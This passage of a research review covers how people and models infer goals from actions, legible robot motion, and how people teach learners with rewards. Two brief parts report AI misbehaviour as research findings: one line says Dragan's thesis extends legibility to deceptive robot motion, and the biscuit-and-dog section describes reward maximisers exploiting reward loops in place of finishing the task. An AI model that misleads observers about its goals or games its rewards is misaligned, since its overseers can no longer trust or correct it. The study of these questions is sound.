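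The agent in this model plans only a limited distance ahead. It examines possible situations up to a randomly drawn limit, then heads for a promising one it has found. It plans again when it arrives or when something unexpected happens. The observer infers the agent's goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends these plans as the agent moves and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the moves. The wasted key is evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, because a short-sighted plan to get that gem predicts the mistake.

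Eight people watched ten sequences of an agent's actions, six of them inefficient or failed. The model's inferences about the agent's goal correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a standard model that puts the randomness in the actions instead of the planning. For example, in one sequence the agent fetches a key and later turns back for another. People and the new model then switch their inferred goal from the yellow gem to the blue one, but the standard model stays with yellow because it treats turning back as a slip.

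The study had only eight participants, so it is a pilot. It also ran the standard model with a single noise setting, although Baker and colleagues had needed settings from 0.5 to 5 to match people in different tasks. The size of the gap is therefore less convincing than the explanation of the turning-back case.

### Adding words to actions

People also say what they want, or part of it. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) put a human and a robot in the same kind of maze and had the human start with a request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Their model treats the pair as a single agent with a joint plan. It identifies which of the robot's actions the human would need to mention, and a language model, GPT-3, estimates how probable the request would be under each plan. In one maze, a request for the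 blue door makes the red gem a less likely goal because it is nearer the red door, and the green gem less likely because the human can reach it alone.

The experiment used 20 animations and 120 people in the United States. Half of the people saw the animations with the requests and half saw them without. At four or five points in each animation, they ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal. The model's inferences had a correlation of 0.965 with the average judgements of people who saw the requests, and 0.925 with those of people who didn't. A version of the model that ignored the requests had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of people who had seen them, so the requests changed how people interpreted the actions.

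The model was also slightly better than people at identifying the true goal. Midway through the animations with requests, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for people. This difference technically makes the model less human-like, but it barely affects a correlation between the model's judgments and people's.

### Language models, alone and in combination

Someone has to write the maze's rules into these models by hand. More recent hybrids use a language model for this. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system that uses a language model to turn written instructions and pictures into a small formal description of the scene and the agent. An inverse-planning program then makes the inferences. The paper compares LIRAS with language models that received the same material and answered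 directly, the strongest of which was OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table gives each system's correlation with average human judgements and, where the data allow, the correlation between one half of the participants and the other.

| What people judged | LIRAS | o3 | Half against half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: what a walker wants | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Food trucks: what the walker believes | 0.80 | 0.52 | – |
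| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | – |
| Astronaut: cost of crossing terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | – |
| Gems: one key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gems: two keys open one door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

LIRAS matches people's inferences more consistently than o3, although o3 does about as well in most of the gem games. The exception is the game with reusable keys. In one of its mazes, the agent walks a few steps up and then turns right, towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, this suggests gem B, because an agent after any other gem would have started with the closer keys on the left. If the key is reusable, it also opens the way to gem A, and both people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally. The o3 model did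 the reverse, rating A and B about equally when keys worked once and picking only B when they were reusable.

Language models have failed in this way before. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how, in 2023, Tomer Ullman altered a classic test in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, it often failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that newer models trained to reason step by step are consistently more robust to changes in the tasks. They attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

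Those tests are mostly about beliefs, but goal inference has shortcuts of its own. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe a walker who passes up Chinese and Mexican restaurants, gets far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back for Chinese. The sensible conclusion is that the walker likes Japanese food best, then Chinese. A hybrid of GPT-4o and inverse planning gave that ranking a probability of 48%, while GPT-4o asked directly gave it 1%. Two methods that have the model reason or reflect repeatedly became more confident that the walker preferred Chinese. This is much like the crude rule that Baker and colleagues tested, by which an agent wants whatever it last moved towards. (The hybrid's correlation of 0.94 in a larger set of these tasks is with an ideal Bayesian calculation.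 No people judged them.)

Gelpí and colleagues did have human scores for a different test, a set of questions about people looking for things in a simulated apartment. Working from text alone, people answered 74.0% of the goal questions correctly, the hybrid 67.5% and GPT-4 34.0%. The hybrid's overall score was fairly close to people's, but its scores on particular kinds of question were not. When the person in the apartment had a false belief, the hybrid scored 46.6% and people scored 76.7%. When the person's belief had just changed, the hybrid scored 80.4% and people 65.0%. GPT-4 alone got 2.7% of these belief-change questions right, far below chance, so it was probably applying a rule that led to wrong answers. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, raised a hybrid's overall score on the goal questions to 72.9%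 by having small specialised models steer a very large one. With video as well as text, people reached 88.5% and the system 76.9%.

The newest hybrids and planning models go beyond mazes. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, gave their model a jointed body and a physics simulator. Sixty people watched somebody start to rearrange toy blocks and judged which of two arrangements was the goal, or saw the result and judged which move came first. The model's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.88, higher than those of GPT-5 or a version without the physics. Physics helps because removing a low block can let the ones above it drop into place, and a model that leaves out gravity fails to infer that purpose.

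The closest match comes from everyday stories. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) asked 1,554 people about scenes such as two people biting from the same burrito. A language model lists what the pair might have done instead and rates each option for effort and social risk. An inverse-planning model then infers how much they wanted the food, how far away a knife was or how close their relationship is. Across the study's six experiments, the correlations between the model's inferences and people's were about 0.99.

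*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that predicts behaviour without inferring goals. ROTE has a language model write many short computer programs that could have produced the observed moves, then weighs them with Bayes' rule. The approach relies on much behaviour following a script, so that an observer can predict what a pedestrian will do at a red light without knowing where he is going. Ten people acted out routines in a grid world, and 25 others watched 20 moves and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as the human predictors overall. It did better than they did on repetitive routines, such as moving in an L-shape, and worse on some with a clear purpose, such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. Predicting moves as accurately as people do is not the same as reaching their conclusions about goals, and Milli and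 Dragan proved that a model can get better at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring goals.

Hybrids have therefore matched people's graded judgements most closely, especially where the rules are unusual. The size of their lead today is less clear, because these comparisons used language models that newer ones have since replaced.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation doesn't measure how confident a model is overall. Suppose that whenever people give the dining room a probability of $p$, a robot gives it $0.25 + 0.5p$. The two sets of probabilities correlate perfectly, but the robot's never rise above 0.75. If it goes ahead only when it is more than 80% sure, it will ask about the plates every time, even when everyone else in the house is certain.

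Averaging can also hide disagreement between viewers. If half of them are sure that a man is going to the dining room and half are sure that he is going to the garden, the average is 50:50. A model that gives 50:50 matches that average exactly but matches none of the viewers. In the 2023 study by Ying and colleagues, people who ticked different gems would produce this kind of average. The standard deviation between viewers in that study was 0.188 without the spoken requests and 0.150 with them. The requests made people's interpretations more alike, which should make any one person easier for a machine to match.

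Half-against-half correlations don't remove the problem, since they compare one average with another. They also make a model look closer to the limit than it is. It is tempting to conclude from LIRAS's 0.79 in the basic gem game, against 0.78 for the two halves, that there is nothing left to explain. But each half is a noisier sample than the whole group. If two halves correlate at 0.78, a model that knew the underlying average perfectly would correlate with the whole group at about 0.94. (For the same reason, the treasure-hunt result of 0.83 against 0.8 leaves more room for improvement than it seems to.)

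The near-perfect figure in Chen and colleagues is for broad averages. In one experiment, each of the 24 averages pools about 320 ratings from 16 stories. This is a good way to test a theory of how relationships affect inference in general, and the results supported the theory. Weights that the model learned from stories about food also predicted judgements about sharing a bed or lending a phone, at 0.977. These results are much weaker evidence of whether the model would agree with a particular person about a particular story.

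Culture is a further complication, because all the participants lived in the United States and the food stories had American settings. A simplified version of the model shows how this could lead to wrong inferences. Suppose two people can either share a burrito or walk away. Eating it is worth 4 units to them if they really want it and nothing if they don't care, and these two possibilities start out equally likely. As in the model, they choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\text{value} - \text{discomfort}}$. If they are close friends and sharing causes no discomfort, seeing them share raises the probability that they really want it to 66%. If they are new colleagues and the discomfort is also worth 4 units, the probability rises to 97%, because only a strong desire would explain sharing despite the discomfort.

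If the colleagues were in a place where people share food with anyone, local observers would say 66%, but a robot with American assumptions would still say 97%. Chen et al. suggest, but haven't tested, that the structure of the calculation may be general, that ideas about which actions are risky vary between cultures, and that individuals differ in how much closeness reduces their discomfort. They also warn that prompting a language model to answer as someone from another culture doesn't fully correct its Western bias, so a version for another community would need data from that community.

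### Could a person predict what the machine will conclude?

Even if a machine's inferences matched one person's perfectly, the match would not test the main claim. The man with the salad will correctly predict the robot's conclusion only if he expects it to think as he does, and he may instead expect a machine to take everything literally.

An experiment could directly test whether people find a robot easier to predict when its inferences are human-like. Participants would watch somebody act, say what they think the goal is, and then predict what a robot watching the same scene will conclude, before learning its answer. Different groups would get different robots: one with human-like inference, one that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes, and one that follows a simple fixed rule. The scenes would have to include cases where the robots disagree, such as a man who walks through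 the hall only because the back door sticks. Researchers would compare each participant's prediction with the robot's actual conclusion before averaging across participants. If the claim is right, people should predict the human-like robot better than the equally accurate one from the start. Repeated rounds with feedback would show whether the advantage lasts once people have had time to learn the other robot's pattern of mistakes.

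None of the studies above did this, though Jha and colleagues came close. In another part of their work, people watched software agents that followed ten hand-written programs, and predicted the agents' next moves about as well as ROTE did. People can evidently learn a simple machine's routine from 20 moves. But those agents patrolled and carried blocks without inferring anything about anyone. The maze animations with the human and the robot would be better material, because they already come with human judgements and a model's conclusions at every pause. A study would still need to ask viewers which gem the model will choose.

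## Experiments on reading a machine's goal from its behaviour

People can also be the ones inferring a machine's goal from its behaviour, which reverses the usual roles in the experiments described so far. For example, once a robot has worked out where the plates should go, the people in the hall it crosses have to work out where it is going. Researchers have studied this kind of inference for more than a decade.

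### Predictable and legible paths

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability (moving as people expect) and legibility (making intentions clear) are different properties and often conflict. Roboticists had often assumed that a robot with the first would also have the second. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compared the two to handwriting. People write a diary in their everyday scrawl, as a friend would expect, and write more carefully when somebody else has to read the result.

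The mathematics of both properties starts from a cost $C$ that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path $\xi$ to a goal is the cheapest one, and the score falls exponentially as the cost rises:

$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]}.$$

For legibility, suppose that the robot started at $S$ and has got as far as $Q$. The model gives the observer's probability for each possible goal $G$ as

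$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \frac{e^{-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\, P(G).$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, $V_G(S)$ is the lowest possible cost from the start $S$, $P(G)$ is the prior, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is inverse planning again. The top of the fraction measures the total cost of the trip if the robot continues efficiently from $Q$, and the bottom measures the lowest possible cost of the whole trip, so a goal is more probable the less effort the robot has wasted on the way to it.

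The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}.$$

A typical weight is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the total time. It counts the early part of a movement more heavily, because the goal of almost any movement is obvious by the end.

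Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (1, 4) and another at (−1, 4). Both cups are equally likely targets, and the cost is path length. The hand reaches for the right-hand cup in a straight line. At (0.25, 1) it is 3.09 units from that cup and 3.25 from the other one. The distance already travelled is the same whichever cup it wants, and both cups were equally far from the start, so those terms cancel:

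$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{-3.09}}{e^{-3.09} + e^{-3.25}} = 0.54.$$

When the hand is a quarter of the way there, the observer can guess its target hardly better than by tossing a coin. If the hand swings out through (1, 1), it has 3 units left to the right-hand cup and 3.61 to the left-hand one, and the probability that it is heading for the right-hand cup is 0.65. The swing makes the whole path about 7% longer. At a steady speed, with $f(t) = T - t$, the legibility score is 0.58 for the straight reach and 0.63 for the swing, but the swing's predictability is three quarters of the straight reach's.

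This formula has no separate rationality parameter $\beta$, because scaling the cost has the same effect. If an observer gives each wasted unit five times as much weight, the two probabilities become 0.69 and 0.95.

The robot also has to swing its hand wider when the cups are close together, to make clear which one it is reaching for. If there are three cups in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the most legible path is straight, since a swing in either direction would suggest one of the other cups.

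### Five people and five expectations

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched slowed-down videos in which a dot, a human whose head was out of shot, or a two-armed wheeled robot called HERB reached for one of two objects that stood close together. Each moved along either a straight path, which the model scores as more predictable, or an exaggerated one, which it scores as more legible.

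Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. A wrong guess scored nothing, and a right guess scored more the earlier they made it. They averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated paths and 5.73 for the straight ones, while random guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The other participants, who knew the target, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the straight paths 0.8 points higher.

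Both differences are in the predicted direction but small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in each measure. The predictability result was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the human as a success, although the p-value they print, 0.28, would not be significant (it may be a misprint for 0.028). The result did not hold for HERB, whose exaggerated path was at least as close to what people expected as the other path.

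To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to come round from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a person. One thought it would move a single joint at a time, in two straight segments. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the last thought it would push against the other object to steady itself.

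It is reasonable to guess that people expect a dot to move in a straight line, but with HERB the five participants thought about the size of its hand and the stiffness of its joints. Each had a different theory of this unfamiliar body, and none seems to have simply imagined their own arm. This is a problem for the idea that people predict a machine by asking what they would do themselves.

HERB's exaggerated path was still easier to read than its straight one, even though the observer model was wrong about what people expected. Someone who expects a clumsy hand to come round from the right will take that movement as a sign that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle. An observer model can apparently be wrong about the details and still get the direction of the exaggeration right.

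### When exaggeration stops helping

The formula has a flaw that a robot maximising the legibility score will exploit. Wasted effort counts equally against every goal, so it cancels, just as the distance already travelled did with the two cups. Suppose the hand overshoots the right-hand cup and ends up at (100, 4), 99 units from one cup and 101 from the other. The model gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.88, the same as if the hand were touching it. A real observer would conclude that the robot had broken down, but the model's observer can't, because "neither cup" isn't on the list of goals.

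Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, use a cost function that penalises high speeds. This makes the problem worse, because the score keeps improving however far out the robot swings. They therefore limit the cost of the path, and call the permitted range a trust region because it is where they trust the model of the observer.

To find out where the ceiling should be, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven paths for the dot, from a straight line up to a path with a ceiling of 320, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the ceiling reached 40 and then stopped rising. They had expected it to fall again after that, but it did not fall significantly. A possible reason, based on the individual responses, is that people watching the wildest paths either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the very end, so the stopping times were little help in measuring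 how they interpreted the middle.

In a follow-up, 90 people saw exactly the first half of the movement, guessed the target, and rated their confidence and how far they believed the dot was going to neither target. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher with the ceiling at 40 than with the straight line or the extreme path. People who saw the extreme path were much more inclined to suspect that the dot was going to neither target, and this effect was considerably stronger than the difference in confidence.

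Plans made up of separate steps have the same weakness. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, had software generate up to 200 different plans for the same goal and choose the most legible. In a logistics problem, the chosen plans were about three times as legible and three times as long as the shortest plan. In a block-stacking problem, they were 2.4 times as legible and more than six times as long, because a planner can repeat a loop of actions that happens to point towards the right goal. With a mild penalty on length, the logistics plans were only 17% longer than the shortest plan and still 43% more legible. These figures come from a simulated observer, though, and the 90-person study gives good reason to doubt that people would find a plan with six times as many steps as needed clear at all.

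Some recent systems let an engineer choose how much a robot exaggerates its motion. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), Shi, Grislain and colleagues trained a generator of robot paths with a setting that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). In simulated reaching tasks, the legibility score rose smoothly as they increased the setting. They have not yet tested it with people. The right setting also depends on the scene, since a robot need not exaggerate its reach when the cups are far apart. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier path generator for ignoring this and requiring someone to tune the exaggeration by hand.

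### Getting used to an odd robot

Perhaps none of this would matter much if people got used to how a robot moves. They should get used to it if they predict machines with a theory they can learn.

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether 25 people could learn to predict a robot's movements by watching it. Each participant watched the robot, HERB, reach for a bottle in 13 positions on a table, and was told to learn how it moved. Before and after this training, participants imagined what HERB would do in six test situations and picked the closest match from videos of three different movements. They chose the real one 62% of the time before training and 77% afterwards, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

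So people did learn, but they still got nearly a quarter of the answers wrong, even though the researchers had made it easy by using one kind of task, an orderly series of examples and alternatives that differed visibly from the real movement. The researchers then changed HERB's objective so that it moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of how people reach. With this less natural motion, improvement levelled off, and some movements never became very predictable even after more than twice as many examples.

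This is the best evidence among these studies that being human-like gives a machine an advantage that practice doesn't remove. But it concerns only the shape of an arm movement, and the training took less than an hour. A person who shared a kitchen with the robot for a year might do much better.

Familiarity also made people more comfortable standing near the robot, and many of them moved closer than was safe. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that less predictable motion might be safer in some situations because it keeps people on their guard.

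### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot, rather than watch one on video. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. The most important order was the third, when the remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

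Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: predictable, legible and functional. Functional motion reaches the cup without hitting anything but may twist about on the way. Legible motion led to the most fluent teamwork, followed by predictable and then functional motion. In one set of snapshots taken at the same moment, the person working with legible motion has already started on the order, while the other two are still waiting.

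In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), a doctoral thesis that draws this work together, Dragan notes that the gap between legible and predictable motion was smaller than the gap between predictable and functional motion. The larger gap should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers generated several functional paths and deliberately used the least legible one. The comparison therefore shows more about how badly a planner that ignores the observer can do than about how it does on average. Some participants thought the functional robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them.

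On the questionnaires, people rated whichever motion was easiest to work with as the one that best matched their expectations. They therefore rated legible motion as more "predictable" than predictable motion, even though the practice round had used predictable motion to set their expectations. In a follow-up where people didn't need to infer the robot's goal, they rated predictable motion as more predictable. So when people tell a researcher that a machine was predictable, they may partly mean that it was easy to work with.

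### Agents that people could barely read

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* that people can be poor at reading goals from movement, though much of the work on legibility assumes they are reasonably good at it. The researchers showed 200 people the moves of an agent on a small grid with two possible goals. People picked the right goal 59.37% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time.

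Yu and colleagues compared two models of these observers' reasoning. Both assume that people use Bayes' rule and think the agent ignores other players. The first model also assumes that people expect the agent to take the best route. It matched 50% of their answers, which is too low to be useful. The second assumes that people expect the agent to move as human players do, which a neural network had learned from earlier players. It matched 58%.

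The second model did better but still described the observers poorly. Assuming that people always get the answer right would have matched 59% of their answers. Both models' predictions of what people would think were also much too confident. On a measure that penalises misplaced confidence, where lower is better, the models scored 0.93 and 0.75, while giving 50:50 odds every time would have scored 0.69.

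Training an agent with the learned model of observers still made its goal easier for people to identify. In the main experiment, on a larger grid, 300 people watched four kinds of agent and named their goals. One agent took the shortest route and another imitated human players. People identified these two agents' goals only 55% to 60% of the time. The other two agents had earned extra reward in training when a model of the observer inferred the right goal from their moves. People identified their goals significantly more often, and did best with the agent trained with the learned model.

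A crude model of people can presumably help in this way because the agent only has to find a few paths that are hard to misread. It doesn't need to know how people would interpret every path it could take.

Of the four agents, the imitating one is the most relevant to the claim about human-like machines, because it moved much as people do and yet people could hardly tell what its goal was. People's ordinary behaviour often doesn't make their goals clear, since they have no reason to signal where they are headed. A designer who makes a machine act like a person shouldn't assume that its goals will be clear.

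Yu and colleagues then paired 400 people with agents in a game where both players had to reach the same type of goal, a star or a triangle, without talking. An agent trained with simulated partners that tried to infer its goal did significantly better than four alternatives. In one layout it first moved up, towards the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to the star. An agent trained by self-play (playing with copies of itself) moved down without making its choice clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at its goal. In another layout the two agents did about equally well.

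The approach relies on people paying attention, because moves made to signal a goal are wasted if nobody reads them. In simulations with partners who ignored the agent's actions, the agent that tried to be understood scored 0.58, while one trained with such partners scored 0.63.

### Knowing what the observer can see

An observer model also has to include what the person can see. Early legibility work assumed that observers could see the robot perfectly. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), point out that a swing to the right is barely visible to somebody sitting beside the robot. Their method projects the path onto the person's field of view and calculates legibility there. For a viewer at the side, the arm may then exaggerate its motion upwards, because the farther bottle looks higher.

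With a simulated arm, people named the correct target 44% of the time when the motion was adapted to their viewpoint, and 20% of the time when it was the standard "legible" motion, which assumes a perfect view. Both figures are low for what appears to be a choice between two bottles, so the standard motion probably misled people. Nikolaidis and colleagues concede that from some angles, moving the arm may not be enough to show the target. In a similar test with a dot, some viewers thought the dot was changing its mind when it swung upward and then came down towards its target.

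People can also misread a robot's movements because they lack information about its surroundings. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. If the robot detours round rubble, the commander sees what looks like a change of destination. The robot therefore has to consider how its plan will look on the commander's map, and may do better to go over the rubble, even though that is harder. When several people are watching, each may need to see a different path to recognise the robot's goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses how to plan one motion for several observers at once.

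Designers also have to decide what the motion should reveal. Somebody who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know whether it will pass on the left or the right, and doesn't much care which room it is heading for. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tests the hypothesis that signalling the passing side is more useful than signalling the destination.

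All of this makes the choice of cost look like the weakest part of the mathematics. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose to stop assuming that the robot and the observer share one. They would collect examples of motion that people would choose or endorse for a task, fit a probability distribution $p_H$ to them, and measure predictability as the average log-probability of each step the robot takes:

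$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N} \log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $g^*$ the robot's goal and $s$ the situation. When people step in to stop or correct the robot, this counts as evidence against the motion that provoked them. Pagliarani and colleagues also want researchers to report which goals the observer was choosing between, a detail that would have exposed the missing "neither cup", and to look at rare events, because one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal movements.

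The interviews about HERB suggest that people who show how they would pick up a bottle themselves are not necessarily showing how they expect a robot to do it. Researchers collecting such examples should ask people how they expect the robot in front of them to move, and in a home they would probably have to ask each member of the household.

### An observer model is enough

Almost none of the robots in these experiments inferred anybody's goal. The researchers told HERB, for example, which bottle to pick up. A model of the people watching made its motion easier to read, and a machine could use that model even if it interpreted human behaviour very differently from the way people do, or didn't interpret it at all.

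The best results therefore support accurate observer models, but give little direct support to human-like goal inference. The two are easy to confuse because the observer model in these experiments is itself a model of human goal inference. The robot does inverse planning on its own motion, from the viewer's perspective. An engineer who has built such a model could also use it to interpret people, which might save some work, but she doesn't have to.

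*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that separates inferring a goal from displaying it. A person and a robot share control of an arm. The robot infers which object the person wants, then moves in a way that shows its inference. People put in 27% less effort than with the ordinary version, because they could see when the robot had inferred the right object and let it continue. The task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The benefit came from displaying the inferred goal, regardless of how the robot inferred it. The movement should also reveal a wrong inference early, which ought to make it easier to correct.

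Dragan's thesis also extends the mathematics of legibility to deceptive motion, in which the robot leads the observer towards the wrong goal.

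## Experiments in which people teach or correct a machine

When people notice that a robot has misunderstood what they want, they usually correct it with brief feedback, such as "good", "no, not those" or a push on its arm. This feedback doesn't state exactly what they want, so the robot has to interpret it. How easy the robot is to teach may depend on whether it interprets the feedback as the person expected.

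### Two ways to take a biscuit

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of what people expect of a learner. It contrasts two kinds. A reward maximiser looks for the behaviour that earns the most biscuits and praise over time. A sign-reading learner treats rewards and punishments as evidence of what the teacher wants, so a biscuit suggests the last move was right and a scolding suggests it was wrong. Both learners end up doing the same thing if the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, but they can behave differently when the task takes several steps.

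Suppose a dog has to walk along a path and go into the house. Its owner gives it one biscuit for every step towards the house and nothing for a step away. On the last tile before the door, the dog can go in, which earns one biscuit and ends the session. It can also step back for nothing, step forward for a biscuit, and keep doing this. If a reward maximiser values a biscuit 10% less for each step it has to wait, pacing back and forth is worth

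$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 4.7$$

biscuits, so it never goes in. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle.

The owner could stop the pacing by scolding the dog for every step back. If a scolding is as bad as a biscuit is good, the dog no longer gains anything by pacing. But suppose there is a flower bed inside the bend of the path. The dog can step into the flower bed and get a scolding, step out onto an earlier part of the path and get a biscuit for leaving the flower bed, then walk forward two tiles to where it started and get two more biscuits. With the same discount, repeating this loop forever is worth about 4.2 biscuits, still far more than the one biscuit for going in. To get the dog into the house, the owner has to reward the steps along the way much less, or reward only the last step.

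The sign-reading learner doesn't have this problem. In the version that Ho and colleagues built, feedback $f$ runs from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a biscuit), and the learner assumes that

$$\frac{P(f \mid \text{the move was right})}{P(f \mid \text{the move was wrong})} = e^{2f}.$$

On a tile with three possible moves, each move starts with a one-in-three chance of being the right one. Rewarding a move with a biscuit raises its probability to 79%, and a second raises it to 96%. The learner then makes that move and has no reason to go back for more biscuits.

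Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, give another reason to treat feedback as information. In their example, a toddler is struggling to open a box when her mother smiles, encourages her and leaves the room. The child keeps trying. A reward maximiser would eventually stop once the smiles stopped, but a learner that took the smile to mean "you're on the right track" would carry on. They add that machines built to maximise people's rewards have often unlearned what they knew, or picked up unintended habits that their trainers didn't notice.

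### Teaching virtual dogs

In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were garden. Participants saw each of the 24 possible moves once, made by a different dog each time, and responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one loop a dog could exploit for reward. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the same person had said a dog would prefer its mix of scolding and praise to nothing.

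Physical and verbal feedback produced similar results. Among another 80 people, 36 of the 40 who gave only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) created loops, as did 35 of the 40 who gave only verbal feedback. People apparently used even electric shocks to signal that an action was wrong.

People reduced their rewards only slowly as a dog improved. In one experiment, researchers programmed the dog to improve no matter what people did, and then to perform perfectly for seven days in a row. By the end, the total reward for one six-step loop through the garden was no longer significantly greater than zero, but people still rewarded each correct step along the path.

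The last three experiments, with 180 people in each, used learners that actually responded to the feedback. Each person trained one of six kinds of learner for ten "game days". Four kinds maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error which moves brought reward, and the other two used a map to plan ahead. Within each pair, one initially expected no reward from untried moves and the other expected a high reward. The other two kinds treated feedback as a sign of what the teacher wanted, and differed in their starting assumptions about what that was likely to be. In Experiment 3a the dogs made a random move one time in five, and in 3b they always did what they had learned. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

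People taught all six kinds of learner to stay mostly on the path. But in all three experiments, they had significantly more success teaching the whole task to the sign-reading learners. The reward maximisers tended to collect rewards on the path without ever finishing. The maximisers that planned ahead were generally harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops.

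People could have fixed this by cutting the rewards that the learners were exploiting, but they didn't cut those rewards more for the reward maximisers than for the sign-reading learners. In Experiment 3a, they gave slightly larger rewards to the maximisers that planned ahead than to the other maximisers. In Experiment 3b, they gave maximisers somewhat larger rewards for the later steps on the path.

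The reward maximisers had trouble because of the way people teach, not because the task was too hard. Ho and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated teachers for each learner, using simple incentives, with a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for going into the garden or walking backwards. All six kinds of learner eventually mastered the task with these teachers, including the ones that read feedback as signs.

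### Inferring intent, or inferring it as people do

These experiments are good evidence that people expect a learner to work out what they mean, but much weaker evidence that the learner should do so as a person would. The learners that failed didn't infer anything about the teacher's goal. The researchers didn't include a learner that infers goals well but differently from a person, which they would have needed to test the stronger claim. They also didn't ask people to learn from the same feedback, so nobody knows how closely the successful learners' conclusions match a person's.

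The successful learners also reasoned quite simply. They assumed that a reward meant the move was right and a punishment meant it was wrong, without inferring why the teacher had chosen that reward rather than another. They were therefore closer to the literal learner than to the pragmatic one.

A learner may not need to infer intent to avoid the loops. In the biscuit example, pacing is worth more than going into the house only if the dog values a biscuit one step away at more than about 62% of a biscuit now. A more short-sighted dog goes straight in without inferring what its owner wants. Ho and colleagues mention that other researchers have built short-sighted machines, which escape the loops but are worse at applying what they have learned to later actions. Comparing the sign-reading learners with such a machine would show how much of their advantage comes from inference.

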